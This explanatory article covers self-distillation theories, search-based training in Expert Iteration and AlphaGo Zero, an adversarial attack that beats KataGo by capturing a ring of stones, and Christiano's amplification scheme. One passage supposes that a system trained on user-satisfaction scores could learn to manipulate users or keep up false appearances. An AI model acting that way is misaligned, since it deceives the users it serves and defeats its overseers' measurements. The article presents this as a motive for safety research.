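If Hinton's explanation is right, the student benefits from the relative probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers. Furlanello and colleagues tested this by keeping the probability of the teacher's top answer and randomly shuffling the rest among the other classes. A target of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for carrot might become 0.90 for dog, 0.02 for wolf and 0.08 for carrot. The shuffled targets still reflect the teacher's confidence in its top answer for each image, but no longer indicate which classes look alike.

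In the other control, the student learned from ordinary labels, with each image weighted in proportion to the teacher's confidence in its top answer.

Students trained on scrambled outputs still did better than their teachers in all four cases, achieving between a quarter and three fifths of the full gain. Reweighting helped in two cases, made no difference in one and did harm in one. This suggests that similarities between classes are only part of what the student learns from.

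However, the differences are small compared with the effect of chance. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from each teacher, changing only the random seed. The two students of the smallest DenseNet had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%, a gap larger than any improvement in the control columns. The average gain was about 1.0 point with intact outputs and 0.4 with scrambled ones, so intact outputs are probably better, but it's hard to say how much the scrambled ones help.

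### Learning the features that the teacher found

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that each network learns only some of the useful features in its training data. For example, a classifier can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and most photographs of cars show both.

Suppose there are two classes, cars and cats, and each has two such features. In 80% of the photographs both features are visible, in 10% only the first is, and in the remaining 10% only the second. During training, a network quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. It can then classify 90% of the training photographs. Once it does so confidently, these photographs hardly affect its training. The other 10% are too few to teach it the missing features, and it memorises them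 by their incidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 90% on new ones.

An ensemble of several such networks will probably have all the features between them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that one network can learn these features from another's outputs, even though it couldn't learn them from the labels, because the outputs contain faint traces of the wrong class. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. A teacher that recognises cats by their eyes might give a photograph of the car a score of 2 for car and 0.1 for cat, while a student that recognises cats by their ears would give cat 0. The student has classified the photograph correctly, but it can match the teacher's output only by learning to recognise eyes.

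With a single teacher, the student can combine its own features with the teacher's. For each class, the two are equally likely to have started with the same feature or different ones. If the feature is the same, the student gains nothing. Otherwise it ends up with both. On average, the student's error in this example falls from 10% to 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for a two-layer network and artificial data with many classes. If μ is the share of images with only one clear feature, a network trained on labels has an error of about 0.5μ, and self-distillation reduces it to at most 0.26μ. In the proof, the student learns first from the labels and then from a teacher of the same design that started from different random weights. If both had started from the same weights, the student would learn nothing from the teacher.

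Some evidence suggests that real images have this structure. Allen-Zhu and Li took the internal signals of a trained network and gave new networks only an eighth of them. In one case, the accuracy of a single new network fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while an ensemble's fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. Apparently many different subsets of the signals are enough to classify most images, and an ensemble can make up for what its members miss.

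The explanation also fits a result from Furlanello and colleagues. Their 16.1-million-parameter DenseNet had an error of 17.69% when trained on labels, but 16.79% when it learned from a network of a different design, even though that network's own error was 19.08%. A worse teacher can help if it has learned different features, but not if it is too inaccurate. A teacher with an error of 30% raised the student's error to 24.9%.

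### Regularising again and again

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) offers an explanation that doesn't involve learning features. Regularisation means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely, usually by favouring simpler solutions. The paper studies regression, where the model predicts a number, and training picks the smoothest curve whose average squared error on the data is within a fixed tolerance. The student is then trained the same way, but on the teacher's predictions instead of the labels.

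One can write the values of such a curve at the training points as a sum of patterns, from broad bends to rapid wiggles. Each pattern has a number d, which is large if the regulariser hardly penalises it and small if it penalises it heavily. Fitting the curve multiplies the strength of each pattern by

d / (d + c)

where a larger c means stronger regularisation. The student starts from targets that have already shrunk in this way and shrinks them again. With a constant c, n fits multiply a pattern by (d/(d + c))ⁿ, so patterns with a small d disappear much sooner.

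Suppose the labels contain a broad bend of strength 10, which is real, and a wiggle of strength 6, which is noise. Let d be 19 for the bend and 1 for the wiggle, and let c be 1. Each fit then keeps 95% of the bend and half of the wiggle.

| | Bend (truth: 10) | Wiggle (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.50 | 3.00 | 9.3 |
| Student, round 1 | 9.03 | 1.50 | 3.2 |
| Student, round 2 | 8.57 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
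| Student, round 3 | 8.15 | 0.38 | 3.6 |
| Student, round 10 | 5.69 | 0.003 | 18.6 |

The early rounds mostly remove noise. By the third round little noise remains, and each further round only weakens the real pattern. After ten rounds the student is worse than the original teacher because it underfits.

Repeated fitting separates the two patterns more sharply than regularising the teacher more strongly in a single fit. With c = 3, a single fit reduces the wiggle to 1.50, the same as the student in round 1, but it reduces the bend to 8.64, while the student still has 9.03. Mobahi and colleagues show that self-distillation therefore differs from early stopping, which here means accepting a larger training error.

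In their actual model, c has to rise because the targets shrink every round while the error tolerance stays the same. Eventually a flat line at zero is within the tolerance, and every later student is zero everywhere. They demonstrated this with eleven noisy points from a sine wave. The fits improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth.

They also ran long chains of self-distillation on image classifiers, some with more than ten rounds. Test accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell, as one would expect from increasingly strong regularisation.

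### Which explanation fits better?

The two explanations make different predictions about models that can't learn new features. Mobahi and colleagues' mathematics describes models of this kind, called kernel models, which only adjust how much weight to give a fixed set of features. Allen-Zhu and Li found that self-distillation improved ordinary neural networks in all twelve of their comparisons but made kernel models worse in ten of thirteen. This favours the feature explanation, but the test was uneven, because they compared each distilled kernel model with the best of ten ordinary ones and each distilled neural network with the average of ten. The regularisation theory also doesn't predict an improvement every time, since more smoothing can only harm a model that is already smooth enough.

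Repeated rounds are more of a problem for the feature explanation. If every new student adds its own features to its teacher's, accuracy should rise until no features are left to find, and the theory gives no reason for it to fall. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) ran three rounds in twelve settings on CIFAR-10. The first student beat its teacher in eleven settings, but accuracy rose in all three rounds in only two. In one typical setting, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then 95.58% and 95.62%.

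This result also differs somewhat from the decline that Mobahi and colleagues observed. Their students learned only from the teacher, whereas those of Pham and colleagues also saw the labels. Borup and Andersen (2021) had shown for regression that including the labels weakens the extra regularisation, which may be why accuracy wavered instead of collapsing. One of Mobahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teachers was also only 80.5% accurate, which left far more room for improvement than Pham and colleagues' networks had.

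Self-distillation can help even when the teacher isn't weak. Pham and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with heavily varied images, which is itself a strong form of regularisation, and self-distillation raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 80.7%. Without the varied images, the gain was only 1.4 points. If self-distillation helped only by adding regularisation, the gain should have been larger without the varied images.

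Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, the first student did reach a flatter minimum than its teacher. But their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, don't fit this explanation. The most accurate student there reached a sharper minimum than its teacher, and the next student reached a much flatter one but was less accurate.

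The two main explanations are compatible, and both effects probably occur. The regularisation theory is exact for regression and explains the eventual decline. The feature theory better explains why strong networks still gain and why a weaker teacher of another design can help. Neither theory predicts how much a given network will gain.

Other researchers focus on the quality of the targets. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) studies the idea that the teacher reduces the influence of wrong labels. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", a teacher that has learned from many other photographs of dogs may still give "dog" a substantial probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly speculates that what the student learns comes from how training examples influence one another's predictions.

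### Better use of the same data

None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality. The student is trained on the original inputs, and usually on the labels too. Even when it isn't given the labels, its teacher has learned from them. In the example of cars and cats, the neglected features were already in the training photographs, but ordinary training stopped before using them.

In the regression example, the data alone couldn't show that the wiggle was noise. The regulariser, which favours smooth curves, treated it as noise. If the wiggle had been real, every round of self-distillation would have made the student worse, starting with the first. So the gain there depends on the designer's assumption that the true curve is smooth, and each round applies that assumption more strongly.

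Keeping the labels can limit the damage. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) considers students that learn from a weighted mixture of the labels and the teacher's predictions. Giving the predictions zero weight reproduces the teacher, so a student trained on the best mixture is at least as good as the teacher, though one has to find that mixture. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, show that several rounds can be much better than one in linear regression, reducing the avoidable part of the error by a factor as large as the number of input variables in the most favourable cases. On real regression datasets, self-distillation cut the total squared error by up to 47%.

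These are best cases, and sometimes distillation doesn't help. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises an analysis of linear regression without regularisation, in which distillation can't beat training on the labels if there are more examples than parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, many solutions fit the data equally well, and a well-chosen teacher can lead the student to a better one.

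## Search as the teacher: Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

In self-distillation, the teacher uses no more computation per example than the student, and the gains usually fade after a round or two. In a game-playing program, the teacher can outperform the student by a wider margin by looking ahead. The student is a network that picks a move without looking ahead. The teacher is the same network combined with a search through thousands of possible continuations, so it improves whenever the student does.

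Two groups developed this method independently in 2017. Anthony and colleagues called it Expert Iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used it to train DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaZero later extended it to chess and shogi.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go board has 361 points, so no program can check every sequence of moves. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move that leads to a new position. For each move a in position s, the program stores the number of times it has tried the move, n(s,a), and the average result of those tries, Q(s,a).

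The search repeats four steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position until it reaches one that isn't in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who will win from there. The original method plays random moves to the end of the game and notes the winner.
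4. **Backup.** It returns along the same path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new result in each move's average.

A single random game reveals very little about a position. But as results accumulate, the search chooses better moves for both players, so the averages move closer to what would happen under good play. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be less reliable, because that average may come from a single lucky result.

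The score used for selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. AlphaGo Zero's rule also uses the network:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + n(s,a))

P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives the move before any search. N is the total number of visits to the position's moves, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second part of the score is a bonus that starts proportional to the prior and shrinks each time the search tries the move. The prior therefore determines which moves the search tries early on, and the average results matter more later.

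The network in AlphaGo Zero has a second output, v, which estimates the value of a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). This estimate replaces the random games in step 3.

### From visits to a training target

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search runs 1,600 simulations. The table shows a possible result with c = 1.

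| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits | 400 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Average result, Q | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Bonus | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Score | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| Target for the network | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The three scores are almost equal because every visit lowers a move's bonus until another move overtakes it. Move B's average is only 0.05 higher than A's, equivalent to winning about 2.5 percentage points more often. That was enough for B to get nearly three times as many visits, even though the network had preferred A.

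The training target for each move is its share of the visits, n(s,a)/n(s), where n(s) is the total for the position. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises B's. In similar positions, the network should then favour B immediately, and a new search can use its simulations to explore what the first search did not resolve.

AlphaGo Zero can also sharpen the target by raising each visit count to the power 1/τ, then dividing each result by their sum. At τ = 1, this gives the shares above. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move.

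One loss trains both of the network's outputs:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first part trains the value estimate v towards z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The second part is the cross-entropy between the search's target π and the network's policy p. The last part discourages large weights θ, with k set to 0.0001. If the network had estimated v = 0.1 for the position above and the player to move won, the first part would be 0.81. The second, using natural logarithms, would be about 1.10, and its minimum would be 0.78, the entropy of the target.

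The network therefore learns its moves from the search and its values from the results of games.

### Expert Iteration in Hex

Hex players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides with a chain. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board. They called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Their first expert was a plain tree search that used random games and 10,000 simulations per move.

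They began by testing what the apprentice should copy. One network learned only the move that the search chose, and another learned the visit shares. After 100,000 example positions, both predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three quarters of the games, and a lead of 50 means winning about 57%.)

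The likely reason is that visit shares reflect how serious a mistake is. If two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, and the network's loss is similar whichever one it favors. If only one move works, it gets most of the visits, and the loss is large if the network misses it. The network therefore learns to be accurate where accuracy matters most. The shares also rank the moves that the search rejected, which helps guide later searches.

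Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from games that the apprentice had played. This raised its strength by another 120 Elo. It won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search that had taught it, which is too close to half to show that the apprentice was better. Still, it matched a search of 10,000 simulations while evaluating each position only once.

The apprentice then guided the search, which added a bonus for moves the apprentice favoured. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Running the network roughly doubled the time per simulation, but that extra time explains little of the advantage, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search.

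A longer run added a value estimate and collected more than 7 million further expert moves. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the slow, search-based experts that had taught earlier apprentices. This is the best evidence that the loop had improved the network well beyond its first teacher.

The final expert, which had been given no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules, played against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-written theorem prover that ruled out bad moves. The expert won 75.3% of games when both programs used 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on a slightly larger board, was not available for testing, so these matches don't show that Expert Iteration had produced the best Hex program.

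### AlphaGo Zero

Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much training computation as their own program. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and no human games. In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. It used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. New networks learned from positions in the most recent 500,000 games. A new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

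For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, because always playing the most-visited move would have led to very few kinds of positions. Silver and colleagues also mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that the search would sometimes examine moves to which the network had given a low probability.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table shows its rating in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move.

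| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had searched with 176 graphics processors. Adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody can measure such odds reliably.

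After 40 days of copying the search, the student was still far behind its teacher. This doesn't mean distillation failed, because the search always uses the latest network and so improves as the network does. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a similar gap in MuZero, a later program that learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of receiving the rules. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero played better with search than without it throughout training. Longer searches helped much more in Go, where precise calculation matters more. If search ever stopped improving on the network's own choices, the network would have nothing more to learn from it.

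Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It matched professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, and was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. Learning from human moves gave the other network a good start, but those moves stayed the same, while the search that AlphaGo Zero learned from kept improving.

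### Why the loop goes up

The loop depends on the program being able to work out things its network has not learned. This is possible in Hex and Go because the rules are exact. The search can determine which position follows any sequence of moves and, if it reaches the end of a game, who has won.

If a network evaluates positions correctly only when one move remains, a search that looks one move ahead can use it to evaluate positions with two moves left. Once the network has learned these evaluations, another search can use it to evaluate positions with three moves left. Correct results can spread backwards from the end of the game in this way, though real training is much less orderly. Search also averages the network's estimates over many related positions, so errors that those positions don't share can partly cancel out.

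Finished games are a second source of correction. The rules determine the winner, however badly the network misjudged positions during the game, and the network is trained to predict that result. But a player can win from a lost position if the opponent blunders, so results from early in training are poor estimates of a position's value under perfect play. They become more accurate as both sides improve.

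Silver and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of policy iteration, a much older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using those estimates to choose better moves. They gave the program the exact rules of Go, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took AlphaGo Zero as a model for tasks that have neither exact rules nor a scoring method.

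### When a search fails to improve the policy

Even with perfect rules, a search can return a worse policy than the one it started with. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain when this is likely. They show that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part rewards the policy for choosing moves with high average results. The second penalises it for departing from the network's prior P. The weight λ is roughly c/√N, so the penalty weakens as the search gets longer. The exact solution gives each move a probability of λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

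Applied to the three moves above, with their average results held fixed, the formula gives these policies:

| Simulations | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 16,000 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A short search stays close to the network's predictions, while a long one relies mostly on its own results. This makes sense because averages over a few simulations are unreliable.

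Visit counts follow the ideal policy closely only when the search runs many simulations per move. Suppose moves A and B lead to even positions, C leads to a certain win, and the network gives C a probability of 0.10. With only four simulations, the search tries A three times and B once under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, and never tries C. The target for C is therefore zero, so training reduces the probability of the winning move towards zero. A player who followed this target would do worse than one who followed the original network.

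Grill and colleagues identify two more problems with short searches. With four simulations, each move's share of the visits can only be a multiple of a quarter. And if the search discovers a strong move late, too few simulations remain for the visit count to reflect the move's strength. They propose computing the ideal policy directly from the average results, and report that this reliably beat the original algorithm in several domains.

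Danihelka and colleagues proposed a different fix in 2022, called Gumbel AlphaZero. It draws a limited number of candidate moves from the network's policy, without repeats, and then eliminates them in rounds. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the method to chemical engineering and gives an example with 200 simulations. All 16 candidates get 3 simulations each, the best 8 get 6 more each, the best 4 get 12 more each, and the last 2 get 28 more each.

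The method comes with a guarantee, and the reasoning is short. One way to draw a random move from a policy is to add a random number g(a), from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability. The move with the highest total is then an ordinary random draw from the policy. Gumbel AlphaZero adds a third term that rises with the move's value:

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a))

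Suppose this changes the choice from A to B. A had the higher total before the third term, so B can have overtaken it only by having a higher value. Every change is therefore an improvement, so the average value of the chosen moves can't fall. The proof requires accurate values for the candidate moves, as *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and a short search with a poor network doesn't produce them.

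Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). It builds the target from estimated values instead of visit counts, and uses the value network's estimate for moves the search never tried. In the example above, C would no longer drop to zero just because four simulations were too few to reach it.

*MiniZero* (2023) reports that Gumbel versions perform comparably to the standard ones with only a few simulations, but can still benefit from more, especially in games that require deeper lookahead. It proposes increasing the number of simulations per move from 2 to 200 over the course of training, while keeping the average at 16. Early in training, the network's values are mostly wrong, so there is less reason to spend much computation searching with them.

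### Training longer or searching longer

Once the loop works, a developer can make the program stronger by training its network longer or by giving it more time to search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training.

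On the 9 × 9 board, training with ten times as much computation cut the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. A network that had needed to search 150 positions per move would therefore need to search only about ten after ten times as much training. The search cannot be reduced below a single position.

Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how much people will use the program. Let T be the compute used for the original training and S the total compute for all the searches the program will ever run. The longer training uses 9T more compute and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6T. For a program that will play only a few games, searching takes less compute than the extra training.

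Jones was surprised that search and training could replace each other so easily. He had expected search to need much less compute, because a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

These figures may not apply to larger games. Jones's program could reach perfect play on a 9 × 9 Hex board after less than three hours on one graphics card, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network still played far worse without search than with it after 40 days. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found that strength grew similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, also fairly small games.

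### A weakness that self-play missed

Self-play trains a program on positions that arise when it plays against itself. A clever opponent may steer the game somewhere else.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a strong open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. The attacker gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo lost this way even when it searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

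KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, but this only partly worked. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against an improved KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker won 56% against a later version that searched 65,536. People can handle these positions easily, so their complexity does not explain KataGo's losses.

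The most likely explanation is that both forms of correction failed for the same reason. If neither side in self-play ever aims for a ring, hardly any game results show that the ring is in danger. A search that stops before the capture relies on the network's value estimates, and averaging ten million of them doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

This also limits what we can infer from the high ratings. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 comes from games against a few other programs, mostly other versions of AlphaGo. Such a rating can be accurate even if the program has a weakness that none of those opponents exploited.

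### Can a network learn Go without search?

Since search takes so much compute, it would be useful to know whether the loop needs it. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program, QZero, that doesn't search during training or play. Its network estimates the value of every possible move, and its policy gives higher probabilities to moves with higher estimates.

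QZero still learns from a slightly better-informed version of itself. After each move, it estimates how good the next position is for the opponent. It then trains the value of the move towards

target = r − V(s′)

where r is the reward, which stays at zero until the game ends, and V(s′) is the opponent's value in the next position. The minus sign appears because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. The value also includes a small adjustment for entropy, which keeps the choice of moves varied. So each position's estimate learns from the estimate one move later, along the games that the program actually played.

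This is hard to start from random weights, because the next estimate is just as meaningless as the current one. Liu and Wang tried it three times with QZero, which learns without search, and each time the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. When they first trained the network on the final results of games and then switched to its own estimates, all three attempts succeeded.

Training took five months on seven graphics cards. The network then settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on an online Go platform. Liu and Wang estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning the original AlphaGo's network without search, which they put at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without search, and top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800.

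QZero's result shows that a network can learn Go from self-play without search, at least to a strong amateur level. It doesn't show that superhuman play is possible without search. QZero's method isn't necessarily worse than AlphaZero's, since QZero was still improving and used far less hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate its games. Liu and Wang say they don't know which approach makes better use of computation.

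Anthony and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Hex. They trained the same starting network with Expert Iteration and with REINFORCE, an older method that learns from game results without search. They measured the computation each method used by the number of times it ran a network. Averaged over five runs, Expert Iteration learned faster and reached a higher level of play. This supports using search, but the comparison covers only one older method.

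### Teaching language models with search from games

Language models rarely work on problems with rules as exact as those of Go. One workaround is to run the search in a game and give the model a written account of the results. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can learn something from such accounts that also helps with mathematics.

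Separate networks learned to play Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a small chess-like game through self-play, using an algorithm related to MuZero. Each network then played new games, running 50 simulations per move. These games began with up to eight random moves to vary the positions.

A program turned the searches into short texts. Each text described the best move, and sometimes compared it with the most visited alternative or mentioned a likely reply. The program checked the descriptions by replaying the moves under the game's rules, and left out anything it couldn't confirm. About a fifth of the examples were simpler questions, such as which moves were legal or what the board would look like after a given move. The main collection had about 15,600 examples.

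The student, a language model, first generated an answer from only the position and the rules. A fixed copy of the same model, also given the text from the search, then supplied probabilities for each token of that answer, and the student was trained to match them. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues used the same training method with examples from a simple rule-based player that doesn't search.

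The tests covered 15 games that none of the models had trained on, and six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average mathematics score and the share of games won.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: rule-based player | Maths: search | Games: before | Games: rule-based player | Games: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
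| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

In the control, the rule-based player's examples gave Qwen3-4B-Base nearly four fifths of its gain in mathematics and two thirds of its gain in games. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, with little training in following instructions, so some of its improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form. For the other models, search-based examples improved mathematics by at most 0.4 points over the control.

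The evidence from games is better. All three Qwen3 set-ups had win rates 7 to 10 percentage points higher with search-based examples than with examples from the rule-based player. Llama-3.1-8B had the same win rate with both. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 games per model. If so, the difference between 35% and 45% is two games.

Training the model directly to write the search-based texts worked less well. Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score rose only to 30.3, and the share of its moves that were legal fell from 65% to 35%. In a separate experiment, training on nine rule variations of each of five games raised its mathematics score to 39.2, so variety in the rules may matter as well as the quality of the search.

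Molfetta and colleagues used search as the teacher, as Expert Iteration does, but their language model never guides the game search, so the search doesn't improve when the model does. Repeating the step that worked in Hex and Go would require a way for the language model to improve the search.

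## Many copies as the teacher: Christiano's amplification and distillation

A search improves a Go network's play by running the network on thousands of positions. Paul Christiano proposed a similar method for questions in ordinary language. A person would ask many copies of a model about parts of a question, and the model would then learn to give the combined answer by itself.

Christiano outlined the idea in *Capability amplification*, first posted in 2016. After DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, he described it in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) as one instance of the same general loop of amplification and distillation. In this loop, a fast policy, A, learns to predict what a slower, amplified version of itself would decide, and this target changes as A improves. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network, and tree search amplifies it. In another system, A might be a question-answering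 model that splits a question into parts and answers each part separately.

The loop settles when amplification no longer changes A's decisions. A's final behavior depends on the amplifier, and nobody has to write down a reward. Christiano was interested in this because he didn't know where to get a reward that accurately reflects what people want.

### Tasks that nobody can score

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that some tasks are too big for a program or a person to evaluate directly. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can tell at a glance which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Waiting to see how a finished system performs might take ten years per example.

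Developers often train systems on a substitute for what they want that is easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard to maximise reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate users or keep up false appearances. Training a model only to imitate people is safer, but it can't then do much better than they do. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, presents the scheme as an attempt to escape this trade-off by training the model only to imitate, but to imitate a person who has many helpers.

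Amplification assumes that a person who can't answer a question can still divide it into easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They could keep dividing these questions until they reach ones that anyone with some training can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

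The person also decides how to combine the answers. In the transit example, this means judging how much money a shorter wait is worth and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn these value judgments along with the facts.

### One round, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the current model doesn't know. In an example from *Capability amplification*, a person has twenty seconds to find a better answer with the model's help:

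1. The person asks the model how to measure solubility. It replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre and gets the answer "360 grams".
3. The same question about sugar gets the answer "2 kilograms".
4. The person compares the two amounts and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

The original question and the final answer then become a training example. The next model learns to give the answer without the questions in between. After enough examples, it should be able to compare other substances too. Somebody who wants to rank salt, sugar and baking soda can then ask the model for whole comparisons instead of single amounts.

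The first model can be untrained. Its answers are useless, so the person ignores them and answers whatever is easy enough to answer alone. The model learns these simple answers, which then help the person answer slightly harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification. In it, the model copies the answers of a person who has access to the model. Other versions could train the model differently, for example with a reward based on the amplified system's judgments.

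### How depth and errors grow

Suppose a person can do one step of a task and can join two halves of a longer one. Each round then doubles the number of steps the model can handle, to 2ᵏ after k rounds. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps, and twenty for more than a million.

Without distillation, which trains the model between rounds, the work would also double each round. A task of 1,024 steps would have to be split into single steps, and people would have to join the pieces 1,023 times. With distillation, each new example takes only two calls to the current model and one join.

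The chance of an error also grows with depth. If each call has a 1% chance of being wrong, ten calls are all correct about 90% of the time, a hundred calls 37%, and a thousand almost never. The table assumes that a task needs every step to be right, that errors are independent, and that joining and training add no errors of their own. The last column shows the results for an error rate of 0.03% per step, roughly what a majority vote among three independent attempts would achieve.

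| Rounds | Steps | All correct, 1% error per step | All correct, 0.03% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 72% | 99% |
| 7 | 128 | 28% | 96% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.003% | 74% |

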